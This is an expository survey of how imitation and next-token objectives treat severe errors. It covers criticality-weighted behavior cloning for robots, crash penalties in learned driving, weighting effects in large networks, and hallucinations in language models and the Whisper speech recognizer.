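*Learning to Search Better Than Your Teacher* (2015) recommends that the learner act first and a mixture of the demonstrator and the learner finish the task. If only the learner finishes, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, which is much harder because the demonstrator no longer provides guidance. If only the demonstrator finishes, the learner gets no information about how its own errors compound.

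### Finding the critical moments in a set of recordings

Ciftci and colleagues developed SCRIM (State CRIticality Measure), which needs no demonstrator on call. It scores every recorded situation by how easily a small error there would ruin the task, then repeats behavior cloning with more weight on the high-scoring situations.

They begin with an ordinary cloned policy and freeze it. A second network, the adversary, adds a small disturbance to each of the policy's actions and learns by trial and error to make the task fail. A third network, the critic, learns to estimate the outcome. The reward is −1 for a success and 0 otherwise, so a higher value from the critic means that failure is more likely. The criticality of a situation is

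C(s) = max over δ of Q̄(s, π*(s) + δ) − Q̄(s, π*(s))

Q̄ is the critic's estimate, π*(s) is the recorded human action, and δ is any disturbance up to a fixed size ε in each direction of movement. In practice, the score uses the adversary's disturbance in place of the one that gives the maximum. A score near zero means no small error matters much at that point.

The size limit must be large enough that some disturbances do harm, but small enough that not every situation looks critical. Ciftci and colleagues chose it by adding random disturbances to the cloned policy. For cube stacking, they chose 0.005, where actions range from −1 to 1. Random disturbances of that size at every step cut the success rate from 72% to 24%.

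The second version of the lemma explains why the method scores recorded situations with a critic trained on the learner. If the learner's errors are small and the human's action is the best one nearby, Ciftci and colleagues show that

lost performance ≤ constant × E_demonstrator[C(s) × (size of the action error)²] + smaller terms

This is the squared error of behavior cloning, with each situation weighted by C(s). The real scores only approximate the C(s) in this bound, partly because the critic's estimates assume that the adversary keeps interfering until the end. Ciftci and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for the design, not as a guarantee.

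Some other methods weight recordings by how good the demonstrated action was. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Generative Trajectory Policies* (2025), for example, gives each recorded action a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated value. This helps when some demonstrations are better than others. But if the demonstrator always takes the best action, weights based on how good each action is for its situation are all equal, and the method reduces to plain cloning. Criticality depends on how bad the nearby alternatives are, so it can identify the moment before a grasp as important even when every demonstration is perfect.

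In a task where a robot picks up a hammer and drives in a nail, the score peaked as the gripper lined up over the handle, before it had touched anything. Ciftci and colleagues tested the scores by letting the adversary act only at the highest-scoring steps, which were 5% to 30% of all steps depending on the task. Success fell by 13 to 20 percentage points on four simulated tasks, compared with 1 to 6 points when the adversary acted at the same number of random steps. Random noise at the high-scoring steps did almost nothing, so the scores reflect vulnerability to particular errors, not to any disturbance. The scores depend on a well-trained critic. When the scores came from networks saved halfway through training, the high-scoring steps were no more vulnerable than random ones on three of the four tasks.

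### What the weights changed

When the robot learned the cube-stacking task by ordinary cloning, its action errors tended to be larger in more critical situations. A uniform objective allows this because most of each recording shows the arm moving through open space, where errors are easy to correct, and only a small part shows the moments that decide the outcome. Those moments may also be harder to copy. Training with the criticality weights largely removed the link between criticality and error size, and raised the success rate.

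The table gives success rates over 100 attempts for each way of weighting the recordings.

| Weights based on | Stack cubes | Turn faucet | Insert peg | Hammer nail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary cloning) | 68% | 39% | 26% | 61% | 48.5% |
| Closeness to the object | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Small movements | 41% | 21% | 5% | 69% | 34.0% |
| Variation in value across actions | 77% | 44.6% | 10% | 65% | 49.2% |
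| Best action's value minus the average | 74% | 33% | 10% | 67% | 46.0% |
| SCRIM | 91% | 47% | 25% | 83% | 61.5% |

The gains from SCRIM on cubes and nails are about four times their standard error, but the eight-point gain on faucets could be due to chance. For cubes and faucets, Ciftci and colleagues reported the best of the settings they tried. With other limits on the disturbance, success was 73% to 83% on cubes, still above ordinary cloning, and 37% to 42% on faucets, about the same as cloning.

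Peg insertion didn't improve, apparently because the cloned policy's errors in that task's critical situations were already fairly small, so the weights had little to correct.

The other rows show the risk of guessing which moments matter. Weighting by closeness to the object almost eliminated success, even though it seems reasonable for a robot to be most careful near the object it is handling. All the weightings were equally concentrated, so the collapse came from which situations they favored. Ciftci and colleagues explain that weighting by closeness gave too little weight to situations that were critical. A robot that never learns to reach the cube properly doesn't benefit from practice at holding it. The two measures based on value did better but still missed the alignment before the grasp. They compare the whole range of possible actions, including wild ones that a trained policy would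 never take.

Ciftci and colleagues also tested SCRIM on a real robot arm controlled by π0.5, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The adversary needed only 50 practice attempts for stacking cubes and 150 for hanging a roll of tape on a hook. Over 25 attempts per policy, success rose from 56% to 76% on cubes and from 56% to 88% on tape. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited, because even if the weights made no difference, gaps this large would appear about 23% of the time on cubes and about 3% of the time on tape.

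Training a network to correct the policy instead of attacking it was less successful with the same number of real attempts, reaching 60% on cubes and 4% on tape. Ciftci and colleagues argue that there are many more ways to break a task than to fix it, so an adversary finds useful actions sooner. In simulation, the corrective method needed 7.5 times as much practice to match SCRIM on cubes, though it learned faster on the hammer task.

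Failed practice attempts are acceptable when stacking cubes but not when driving cars, so Ciftci and colleagues rebuilt their real cube-stacking recordings in a simulator and trained the adversary there. The scores from the simulator peaked at the same phases as those from the real robot, and weighting by them raised success in the simulator from 40% to 66%. The team has not yet tested whether that improvement carries over to the real arm.

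SCRIM also measures only whether the task fails. A cube that lands slightly off center and a cube that the arm throws at a bystander would each count as one failure. To distinguish them, engineers could replace the reward with a table of penalties for different failures, but they would have to choose the penalties themselves.

### When a network ignores its weights

Weights on errors change what a network learns only if it can't reduce some errors without increasing others. A large network can often fit every training example, and then the weights don't change what it learns.

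Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with one class counting up to 256 times as much as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weightings made no visible difference. The same happened with BERT, a language model that they trained to recognize paraphrases, but only after more than 100 passes, whereas developers normally stop after three or four.

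The cause lies in the shape of the log loss. Let m be the network's margin on an example, meaning how strongly it favors the correct answer. Once m is large, the loss is close to e^(−m), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. That matters a lot when the margin is 5 but hardly at all when it is 500, and training keeps increasing the margins. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that when a straight line can separate two classes, gradient descent approaches the same boundary whatever the weights, which affect only how fast it gets there. Their upper bound on the remaining difference from that boundary is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from 1,000 steps to a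 million only halves it. If no line separates the classes, the weights do change the final boundary.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replied that the fault is in the loss and not in the size of the network. They propose a loss that falls more slowly, such as 1/m for large margins. Since

w × (1/m) = 1/(m/w)

a weight of 256 now has the same effect as dividing the margin by 256, however large the margin becomes. On two image datasets with networks that fit all their training data, this loss was up to nine percentage points more accurate than the weighted log loss. The best weights were larger than the usual ones. In the case Wang and colleagues analyzed, a class that was ten times rarer needed about 1,000 times the weight.

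This remedy is for choices between categories. Robots and cars often learn continuous actions with squared error. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) found the same problem there in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. They proved that linear models with more parameters than examples, and very wide neural networks, reach essentially the same solution with or without weights if they train until they fit all the data. In the linear case, every training step moves the parameters along some combination of the training inputs, and only one such combination fits every example, so weights change the steps but not the final parameters. A penalty on large parameters helps only if it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse.

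SCRIM's weights did have an effect, which suggests that its policies had not fit every recording exactly. Human demonstrations are inconsistent, and developers usually stop training before a network has memorized them. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied what weights do before that memorization. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had made similar progress on all four by step 70.

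In their simplified model, the time needed to learn to tell rare classes apart, compared with common ones, grows with the square root of how much rarer they are. A hazard 10,000 times rarer than ordinary driving would take about 100 times as long to learn. Developers who stop training once overall performance levels off could easily stop before the system has learned the hazard. Weighting errors by their consequences would help prevent this.

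When a network fits all its training data, changing the data works better than changing the weights on its examples. Elkan's formula treats keeping one in 1,000 ordinary examples as equivalent to giving each of them a weight of 1/1000. Byrd and Lipton found that this equivalence fails for large networks, where removing examples still changed the predictions after the weights had stopped mattering. Stopping training early or penalizing large parameters restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting, did not. With either fix, a safety weight's influence depends on when training stops or how strong the penalty is, and neither setting reflects how much harm an error does.

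### Large weights and missing recordings

Where weights do work, large ones reduce the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would carry about as much information. Suppose 1% of the recordings show critical situations. Giving them ten times the weight of the others reduces the effective sample size to about 60% of the dataset. Giving them 100 times the weight reduces it to about 4%, and 1,000 times to about 1.2%, so the other recordings contribute almost nothing.

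SCRIM avoids this by keeping its weights mild. Ciftci and colleagues convert each score to z, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average, and make each weight proportional to e^(z/T), where the constant T controls how concentrated the weights are. They choose T to reach a target effective sample size, between 41% and 70% of the dataset in their simulated tasks. For cube stacking, a situation three standard deviations above the average gets about 4.6 times the weight of an average one. More concentrated weights did almost as well on that task, with 87% success at an effective sample size of 9%.

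These weights differ far less than the real harms do. If a crash is a million times as bad as a slip, weights of 4.6 to 1 correct the objective only slightly. But weights of a million to one would leave the network learning from a handful of crashes and near misses. More recordings of critical situations would ease this tradeoff, because they could be weighted heavily without making the network depend on just a few.

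Weighting can't help with situations missing from the recordings. If a careful driver never skidded, the recordings contain no skid recoveries to copy, whatever the weights. SCRIM can identify the moment just before a grasp as critical, but if every demonstrator lined up perfectly, the robot has no example of how to recover from a bad alignment. Ciftci and colleagues suggest using the scores to decide where to collect more demonstrations. For the car, that could mean having the driver demonstrate skid recoveries at the bends with the highest scores.

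## Adding explicit crash penalties to imitation of human driving

When the recordings of human driving contain no skids, developers can create artificial examples. They can also penalize crashes explicitly. This suits driving because engineers know in advance that the worst errors are hitting something and leaving the road, so they can add a penalty for each to the imitation objective. The car still learns everything else from the human recordings, such as how to merge and when to yield.

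### Inventing bad situations

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) was an early attempt by Waymo, a self-driving car company, to add crash penalties to imitation. It trained a network on about 60 days of continuous human driving. The network received a top-down drawing of the road, with other road users as boxes, and planned the car's path for the next two seconds. With imitation alone, the car sometimes got stuck behind or hit a vehicle parked on a narrow street, even though there was room to pass.

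Imitation also let the network learn a shortcut. Its input included the car's recent motion, and a human who is about to stop is usually already slowing down. A network can therefore predict stops accurately without detecting stop signs, but when it drives the car itself, it never begins to slow. To counter this, Bansal and colleagues hid the past motion in half of the training examples.

They also altered the recordings. They shifted the car by up to half a meter midway along its path, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to where the human ended up. These examples showed the network how to recover, and some of them ran into other vehicles or off the road. New loss terms penalized both. The one for collisions was

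collision loss = average over the map of P(car is here) × (1 if another road user is here, otherwise 0)

The penalty depended on the altered examples. The human drivers had no collisions, so once the network had learned to stay near their paths, there was almost nothing for the penalty to correct in the real recordings.

This loss distinguishes a crash from a harmless drift, but it measures a crash by the area of overlap. A pedestrian might cover a quarter of a square meter and a parked car eight square meters, so driving right over the pedestrian would add less to the loss than clipping a tenth of the parked car.

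Bansal and colleagues tested five versions in simulation, with 20 scenes per test. All five could follow a lane and stop at red lights. When the test started the car off-center before a bend, plain cloning never recovered. Versions with the altered recordings recovered in the half of the scenes where the car was moving more slowly, and the two versions that also reduced the role of imitation always recovered.

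Passing the parked car was harder. With the penalties at full strength, the car still hit it about half the time, and halving the weight on imitation didn't help. The version that worked switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the training examples and had two collisions in 20 scenes. Averaged over all the examples, this is the same objective as halving the weight, so the improvement came either from how the random switching affected training or from luck, not from a heavier penalty on crashes. In a test with a slow car ahead, halving the weight worked better than random switching.

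### A penalty alongside the log loss

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, let the car practice in a simulator instead of altering its recordings. Their team, also mostly at Waymo, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. Their method, BC-SAC, combines behavior cloning with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Apart from a bonus for randomness, it maximizes

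E_learner[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E_demonstrator[ln π(a | s)]

The first term sums the rewards R over the situations the learner encounters, discounting later rewards by γ. The second term is the negative of behavior cloning's log loss, weighted by λ. In situations far from any recording, the second term gives little guidance, so the reward mostly determines what the car learns.

The reward contains only penalties:

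R = −max(1 − d_vehicle, 0) − min(max(1 + d_edge, 0), 2)

Here d_vehicle is the distance in meters to the nearest other vehicle, and d_edge is how far the car is beyond the edge of the road, which is negative while it is on the road. Each penalty starts when the car comes within a meter of another vehicle or the edge of the road. This worked better than a flat penalty of 1 for each failure, but the relative sizes of the penalties are crude. A car one meter off an empty road gets twice the penalty of a car touching another vehicle, and neither penalty depends on speed.

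To find dangerous scenes, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether an existing Waymo planner would crash, or nearly crash, if it drove the scene again. They trained all four methods in the table on the hardest 10% of scenes. The table shows the percentage of test scenes in which each method hit something or left the road.

| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Unfiltered scenes | Distance covered, relative to human |
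|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88% |

The unfiltered scenes come from a separate collection, so their failure rates aren't directly comparable with those in the other columns.

Lu and colleagues report over 38% fewer failures on the hardest scenes than with adversarial imitation, a method related to GAIL. The failure rate fell from 4.21% to 2.59%, or from roughly 51 failures to 31 in a test set of about 1,200 scenes. Relative to behavior cloning, the reduction was 55%. The exact size is uncertain because each figure averages only three training runs, and the rate for adversarial imitation varied by about one percentage point between runs.

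BC-SAC's advantage over adversarial imitation shrank from 1.6 points on the hardest 1% of scenes to 0.4 points on the hardest 50%. On unfiltered scenes, BC-SAC failed slightly more often, though the difference is within the variation between runs. Adversarial imitation, which practices in the simulator but has no crash penalty, beat cloning by 1.6 points on the hardest scenes. So perhaps half of BC-SAC's improvement over cloning came from practice and half from the penalty, although the methods also differ in other ways.

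BC-SAC also covered less distance, which gave it fewer chances to crash. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car went considerably farther without much loss of safety, but a large reward made it less safe.

### Training only on the hardest scenes

Training on selected dangerous scenes is a cruder remedy than adding a crash penalty, and it had only limited success. The table compares failure rates after training on different sets of scenes.

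| Training scenes | Cloning, hardest 1% | Cloning, unfiltered | BC-SAC, hardest 1% | BC-SAC, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (6.4 million) | 9.74 | 4.35 | 3.72 | 3.35 |
| Hardest 10% (400,000) | 5.79 | 3.64 | 2.59 | 2.81 |
| Hardest 1% (40,000) | 7.66 | 6.85 | 3.61 | 3.38 |

Cloning improved when it trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. When it trained on only the hardest 1%, it did worse than with 10% on every test, including the hardest scenes, and its failure rate on unfiltered scenes nearly doubled. It still did better on the hardest scenes than after training on all the data. Lu and colleagues explain that imitation needs a lot of data because it has to infer what drivers care about. BC-SAC gets part of that information directly from the penalty, and its failure rates changed much less.

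### Traffic that cannot react

In Lu and colleagues' simulator, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. The team examined a sample of 40 failures each from BC-SAC and adversarial imitation. In 15 of the BC-SAC failures and six of the adversarial imitation failures, another vehicle ran into the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been, though some real drivers would have braked.

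In this sample, BC-SAC clipped other objects half as often as adversarial imitation and left the road less often. But seven of its failures came from straying into another lane or merging badly, while adversarial imitation had no such failures. The reward didn't cover lanes or traffic rules, so the car could learn them only from the recordings.

Replayed traffic can also make bad driving look safe. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that cuts in narrowly. In a replay, the other driver continues as recorded, but a real one might brake suddenly or swerve. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a car stops on time, sets off slightly late, and gets hit from behind by a replayed vehicle.

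Crash penalties computed against replayed traffic may train the wrong behavior. In *iPad* (2025), collision scores computed this way correlated negatively with how well saved versions of a driving network later drove among traffic that reacted. *PerlAD* (2026) instead trains with a model of how other road users respond, and its driving improved as the share of reactive scenes increased.

Even with better traffic, designers still have to choose the penalties. *WorldRFT* (2025) uses −1 for any collision and 0 otherwise. In *DeFIX*, Dagdanov, Eksen and colleagues (2022) chose penalties by experiment, subtracting 1,500 for a collision and 100 for standing still for a minute, which makes a crash 15 times as bad as the wait. Such ratios may produce good driving in a simulator, but they aren't estimates of harm, and a single collision penalty is the same for a scraped bumper as for an injured pedestrian.

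### Why distance from the human's path misleads

Developers often evaluate a cloned driver by how far its planned path is from the human's. This is quick and needs no simulator, but it has the same weakness as the training objective. In 2018, Bansal and colleagues found that their plain cloned network stayed closer to the human's path on 10,000 test examples than their final version did, although it drove far worse. Codevilla, López and colleagues found the same year, in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, that two models with identical prediction error could drive very differently.

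*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared path scores with scores from simulated driving on nuPlan, a collection of 1,300 hours of real driving. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Planner | Closeness to human's path | Driving, replayed traffic | Driving, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules for following the car ahead | 38 | 76 | 77 |
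| Small network that can't see other traffic | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Rules that simulate 15 options and pick the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |

The small network had the best path score of any planner in the comparison, even though it received only the car's own motion and a line along the middle of its lane, with no information about other vehicles or pedestrians. The simple rules, which were over 20 years old, sometimes chose a different lane from the human, which was safe but sharply lowered their path score. The third planner succeeded partly because it picks options using a formula much like the one used to grade its driving.

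*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) explains why prediction error can be a poor guide to driving quality. A car that merges left and a car that merges right can be equally far from the human's path, even if one hits a vehicle in the next lane. Across 82 versions of a driving model in the CARLA simulator, the best existing measure of prediction error had a correlation of about 0.61 with driving quality. Giving more weight to errors where the network was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69. Uncertainty can indicate that a situation is rare or difficult, but it doesn't measure harm.

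The mismatch persists in newer systems. Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between path error and simulated driving score among seven planners, of which UniAD had the lowest path error but the second-worst driving score. *Lao Siji* reports that longer training on recordings gave the lowest path error among a group of related policies but also added the most scenes in which the car failed through its own fault.

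A score that accounts for collisions and leaving the road does better. Among eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between such a score and the driving score in simulation. Its collision component had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. Progress along the route had a correlation of 0.83, though eight planners are too few to say much about the components. The driving score also weights some mistakes oddly. Under one common protocol, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score for a route by 0.5, and each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7. Two slow-driving penalties therefore lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does.

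### Reinforcement learning after imitation

*Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning after imitation can give crashes too little weight even when the reward includes them. The model learns to predict human movements much as a language model predicts tokens. It then samples several paths for each scene and receives rewards for comfort, progress and keeping to the speed limit, but no reward at any step where it collides or leaves the road.

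The trouble comes from how GRPO, a popular training method, scores each path against others from the same scene. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that in one scene seven paths earn 1 and an eighth crashes and earns 0. In another scene, seven paths earn 0.95 and the eighth is a little jerky and earns 0.93. The crash and the jerky ride both score −2.65, so training discourages them equally. Nearly 80% of the groups in Tang and colleagues' data contained no safety violation, so small differences in comfort dominated the training. Tang and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with a fixed number, which in this example makes the crash count 50 times as much as the jerky ride.

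When researchers break down results by type of scene, the largest gains tend to be in difficult scenes. In *CRAFT* (2026), reinforcement learning helped most with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, obstacles, and turns at intersections. *Lao Siji* compared further training on recordings with a final policy that also learned from driving in reconstructed scenes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the final policy scored 0.38 higher in right turns, 0.30 higher in left turns and 0.23 higher in lane changes. In turns, the number of scenes that ended with the car off the road fell from 14 to 6. Scores for highway cruising and following a lane in town reached 0.96, which left little room for improvement.

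Overall collision rates can fall substantially. *RAD* (2025) combined imitation with reinforcement learning in scenes reconstructed from recordings, and reports a collision rate one-third that of imitation-based methods. Results in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) were more mixed. Reinforcement learning cut the rate at which the car left the road from 24% to 12%, but progress fell from 54% to 48%, and close encounters became slightly more common when the count included those that weren't the car's fault.

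Imitation may not be necessary with enough training. Reinforcement learning alone did poorly in Lu and colleagues' study, but *CaRL* (2025) used it with a simple reward and 500 million training samples on nuPlan. It scored 91.3 with replayed traffic, compared with 89.6 for a strong imitation planner. When traffic reacted to the car, the scores were 90.6 and 82.7. Rule-based planning still scored above 92 in both settings.

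Much of the recent training doesn't expose the planner to situations caused by its own mistakes. According to *LaWanle* (2026), most training after imitation still starts from situations in the recordings, even when it uses safety scores as rewards. Gong, Wang and colleagues (*Learning from Mistakes*, 2026) let the planner drive in simulation until it gets into trouble. They then look for earlier moments at which it could still have recovered, search its possible paths for a feasible one, and train it to choose that path. They discard situations from which it could not have recovered. The improvement was especially large on a test of difficult, unusual scenes.

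Unusual scenes remain a serious weakness. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning. It had close encounters in about 3% of its developers' simulated scenes. In *OpenLongTail* (2026), a version of the model collided in 58.8% of rare events such as work zones and encounters with uncommon vehicles. Supervised training on additional recordings, with no crash penalty, cut this to 11% or less, and to zero in the better versions. The percentages suggest a test of only about 18 events, so zero collisions doesn't mean the problem is solved.

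In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025), fine-tuning on a mixture of collision scenes and ordinary driving improved collision avoidance by about 30% and preserved performance in ordinary driving. Too large a share of collision scenes made ordinary driving worse, while too small a share did little for safety.

Takeovers by human drivers also provide information about danger. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) used recordings of these takeovers to retrain a driving model that was already on the road. Across five types of challenging scene, its success rate rose from 70.9% to 81.6%, compared with 75.3% for directly imitating the takeovers. In one scene, a pedestrian stepped into the car's path. The original model braked at about 2.5 meters per second squared and hit the pedestrian, while the retrained model began braking earlier and reached about 3.8.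 A car traveling at 36 kilometers per hour stops in 20 meters at the first rate and 13 meters at the second. A comparison method that optimized predefined collision-avoidance objectives did slightly better with oncoming cars, whose movements are fairly predictable, but improved little in the other scenes.

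## Which errors next-token prediction leaves in text

Next-token prediction scores a wrong digit in a drug dose by the same formula as a choice between two synonyms. Engineers can penalize collisions in a driving simulator because the simulator can detect them, but text has no comparable signal for a serious error.

### A synonym and a dose

Suppose that at some point in a passage, writers choose between "begin" and "start." They choose "begin" 30% of the time, and the model gives it a probability of 20%. Elsewhere, a leaflet states a dose. Writers always put the right digit there, and the model gives that digit 98%. The average log losses are

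synonym: −0.3 ln 0.2 − 0.7 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.639 nats

dose: −ln 0.98 ≈ 0.020 nats

The model seems to do about 32 times worse on the synonym, but the comparison is unfair. Nobody can predict which synonym a particular writer will pick, so even a perfect copy of the writers would have a loss of 0.611 nats there. At the dose, a perfect copy would have a loss of zero. Training can reduce only the excess over these minimums, which is the forward KL divergence at that position:

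synonym: 0.639 − 0.611 ≈ 0.028 nats

dose: 0.020 − 0 = 0.020 nats

The harmless synonym mismatch still adds more to the loss than a 2% chance of a wrong dose, which would have to rise to about 2.8% to add as much. The synonym also affects training more. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's log odds equals the gap between the model's probability and the writers', which is 0.10 for the synonym and 0.02 for the dose. Ordinary text also contains far more synonyms than doses.

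Even the loss at dose digits alone doesn't show how many wrong doses a model will write. Suppose one model gives the right digit a probability of 98% at every dose. Another gives it 100% at 49 doses out of 50, but at the fiftieth it gives the right digit 36% and a wrong one 64%. Both have an average excess loss of 0.020 nats. If each model always writes its most probable digit, the first makes no mistakes and the second gets one dose in 50 wrong. If they sample from their probabilities instead, the first gets 2% of doses wrong and the second about 1.3%.

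### Facts that text rarely mentions

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this stage produces plausible false statements, or hallucinations, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn from other sentences, but birthdays don't, so if a person's birthday wasn't in the training text, the model can only guess or abstain.

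The log loss can favor guessing. Suppose that half of the texts about little-known people give a birthday and the other half describe it as unknown. The table compares two models that have no information about one such person and spread their guesses evenly over 365 dates.

| Model | Chance of stating a false date | Average log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a date as often as writers do | 49.9% | 3.64 |
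| Answers "unknown" 99% of the time | 1.0% | 5.26 |

The cautious model makes about one-fiftieth as many false statements, but its loss is 1.6 nats higher, the same increase that 57 synonym mismatches like the one above would cause.

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on false statements for a simplified setting, in which each question has one randomly chosen right answer and the training text contains no errors. With 99% probability, whatever the training method,

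false-statement rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s is the singleton rate, the share of examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. E is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. If 20% of a billion examples are singletons, the lower limit on the false-statement rate is about 18.9% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also describe a method with δ = 0 whose false-statement rate is at most about 20%, so the limit is nearly exact.

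The singleton rate matters because it estimates how often the model will face a fact it has never seen. Such facts are missing from the training data, just as skids are missing from a careful driver's recordings. The model may well remember a birthday it saw once, in which case its false statements are about people whose birthdays never appeared.

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. Suppose the statements that the model gives a probability above some threshold make up 60% of its total probability but only 50% of real text. Then δ is 0.1, and scaling those probabilities down would lower the log loss. Pretraining therefore tends to bring δ close to zero. In this setting, a model that never made anything up would need a large δ and so would have a higher loss.

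A more general version of the theorem also covers models too limited to learn a pattern. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two. After "completely out of," it makes the same prediction whether the sentence began with "she" or "he," although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind." Kalai and colleagues show that the model must be wrong at least half the time on such a pair of sentences.

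Kalai and colleagues note that a model that matched the training distribution exactly would avoid these errors, but would need a prohibitive amount of data. A model that matches it imperfectly makes false statements about rarely mentioned facts, regardless of how much harm those statements do. The bound is the same for the birthday of a minor poet and the maximum dose of a seldom-used drug. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that an invented meaning for an acronym is less harmful than an invented capacity limit for an elevator.

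The account doesn't explain every hallucination. Kalai and Vempala (2023) gave an earlier version of the theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They found no statistical reason for pretraining to produce false statements about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, such as references to books and articles, yet models have invented many references.

Kalai and colleagues separately argue that hallucinations survive later training because of how models are tested. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know," so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who select models by such scores will favor guessing however they train the models, so this is a criticism of the tests and not of next-token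 prediction.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the pretraining account on models small enough to control. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 statements about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. They found the same relationship when they fine-tuned four larger language models on invented biographies, using only the next-token loss. The models had no later training, so these errors can be traced to the objective and the data. But Miao and Kearns counted a wrong birth date the same as a wrong employer, so their results don't measure how severe the errors were.

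### Invented passages in transcripts

OpenAI's widely used speech recognizer, Whisper, for example, writes a transcript one token at a time. OpenAI trained it to predict the tokens of existing transcripts from the audio. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through it in the spring of 2023. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

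To find invented text, Koenecke and colleagues transcribed each recording twice, looked for added words that differed between the two runs, and checked the results by hand. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter." The first transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added text about an egg wash.

Whisper invented passages for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. That is probably an undercount, because the method misses inventions that were identical in both runs. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something Koenecke and colleagues considered harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, made-up names, relationships or health conditions in 13%, and false signs of authority, such as links to websites, in 8%. In one transcript, a story about a boy and an umbrella turned into an account of someone killing "a number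 of people."

The usual measure of a speech recognizer's accuracy is the word error rate, which divides the number of substituted, missing and added words by the number of words spoken. Koenecke and colleagues point out that this rate can conceal the harm done by invented sentences. A reader who sees "orchestra violence" can guess that the speaker said "orchestra violins," but has no way to tell that the speaker never said a fluent extra sentence.

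The inventions also affected a larger share of recordings from people with aphasia (1.7%) than from other speakers (1.2%). People with aphasia pause more, and on average 41% of the time in their recordings contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the other speakers. In both groups, recordings with longer pauses tended to have more inventions.

It is less clear whether these errors come from imperfect matching or from copying the training data too well. Some of the phrases Whisper invented were like "Thank you for watching!" If online videos often end with that caption over silence or music, a model that writes it during a pause is matching its training data. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that such videos are the source, but their evidence is a news report that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe YouTube videos for another model, which doesn't establish what Whisper itself was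 trained on.

By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 recordings still led it to invent text. Recognizers from five other companies invented none on the same recordings, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. But they had selected those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the other systems could have failed on different recordings. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four other recent recognizers on files that contained only noise, and they produced text for 25% to 36% of the files. Some of these systems were also trained with reinforcement learning, which makes the cause harder to isolate.

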